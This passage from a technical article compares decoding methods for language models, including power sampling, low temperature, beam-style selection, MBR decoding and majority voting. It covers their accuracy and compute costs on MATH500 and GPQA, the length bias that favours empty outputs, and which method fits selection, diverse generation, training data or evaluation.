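In the worked example, 1,000 candidates at temperature 0.5 would include about 595 that begin with A, 381 that begin with B and 24 empty ones. Multiplying these counts by 0.2, 0.82 and 1 gives total weights of 119, 312 and 24, so the A outputs hold 26% of the weight, as they should.

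Azizi and colleagues compared the methods on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with Qwen2.5-7B and α = 4.

| Method | Accuracy | Time relative to ancestral sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 49.8% | 1.00 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 1.24 |
| Repeated rewriting | 70.6% | 28.3 |
| Look-ahead continuations | 70.8% | 2.5–3.5 |
| Weighted parallel candidates | 71.5% | 1.61 |

Low temperature alone accounts for 13.0 of the 21.7 points between the first and last rows. Karan and Du also compared their method with a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. That version scored 74.0%.

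### Whether these samplers reach their target

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that the fast samplers remain far from the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. When they ran the weighted-candidate method with 64 candidates, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the pool was equivalent to only about eight equally weighted candidates. By the end, all 64 descended from six distinct beginnings. The look-ahead method has a similar weakness, because one very probable continuation dominates each average.

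They then tried a much simpler rule. It runs 16 samples at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable partial answers and copies them to refill the pool of 16. This is close to a beam search over blocks of sampled text. On MATH500, it scored 70.0% with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, against 70.6% for the weighted-candidate method and 63.1% for low temperature alone. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 29.7%, below the 31.4% for low temperature, which the weighted-candidate method beat by only half a point. The gains from power sampling therefore seem to come largely from keeping probable candidates, and they depend on the task.

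To test the distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B then scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, higher than with any sampler. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, below the 46.6% it reached with the weighted-candidate method. Training made the Qwen2.5-7B base model produce very short outputs, so they report no score for it.

The arithmetic of length bias explains the collapse. Suppose N equally good outputs hold nearly all the probability and the empty output has probability ε. Under the power distribution, the good outputs have a total weight of N × (1/N)^α = N^(1 − α), and the empty output has a weight of ε^α. The empty output therefore takes more than half of the probability when

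N > ε^(−α/(α − 1))

With ε at one in a million and α = 4, this happens when N exceeds 100 million, and 27 choices between two wordings are enough for that. The samplers avoid this problem because they do not reach their target, much as search errors keep a narrow beam from producing empty translations. Length normalisation is another way to avoid it. Choosing the most probable of several samples from the base model gave 62.6% when ranked by total log-probability and 67.2% when ranked by the average per token.

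Power sampling can also make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 55% of the time and another 60% of the time, and on each question always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. If sharpening changes these figures to 45% and 95%, the average accuracy of one sample rises from 57.5% to 70%, but a vote over many samples now gets the first question wrong. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studies this conflict and changes the target distribution to preserve the variety that voting needs. In Zenn and Geiping's tests, voting over power samples mostly beat ordinary voting on MATH500 but lowered accuracy on GPQA and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

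### Which rule for which purpose

The best rule for choosing a single answer depends on what the user can check. If a reliable scorer exists, reranking samples with it is the most direct choice. Without one, a majority vote suits questions with a short final answer, and MBR decoding suits translations and other texts with many good wordings. Beam search is still sensible when an input has only one or two good outputs, as in grammar correction. Power sampling is promising for mathematics, but low temperature delivers much of the gain with a fraction of the compute. Probability and correctness are generally too loosely linked to expect similar gains on other tasks.

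Sampling is better than MBR decoding or reranking for producing varied text, because those methods push every request with the same input towards the same output. Ancestral sampling or a mild cutoff can work for a strong model, but a weak one needs a stricter cutoff to remove its mistakes. Strong sharpening removes too much variety, although a little can help when someone wants many attempts at one problem. In Talwar and colleagues' tests with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, α = 1.5 raised the chance that at least one of many attempts was right, and higher values lowered it.

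When outputs will be used as training data, the choice of method depends on what the new model should learn. A student model that needs one good output per input learns well from targets chosen by MBR decoding or reranking. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) similarly trains a model to imitate the power distribution, which moves the computation for the search from use to training. A model that should keep the full range of the original needs ancestral samples, or samples with as light a cutoff as their quality allows, mixed with human text.

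Of these rules, only ancestral sampling is suited to measuring a model, because averages over its samples estimate the model's own averages. Even a light cutoff can hide rare failures. With a cutoff of 0.5%, for example, Shi and colleagues' German–English model would never produce an empty translation, however many samples a tester drew.
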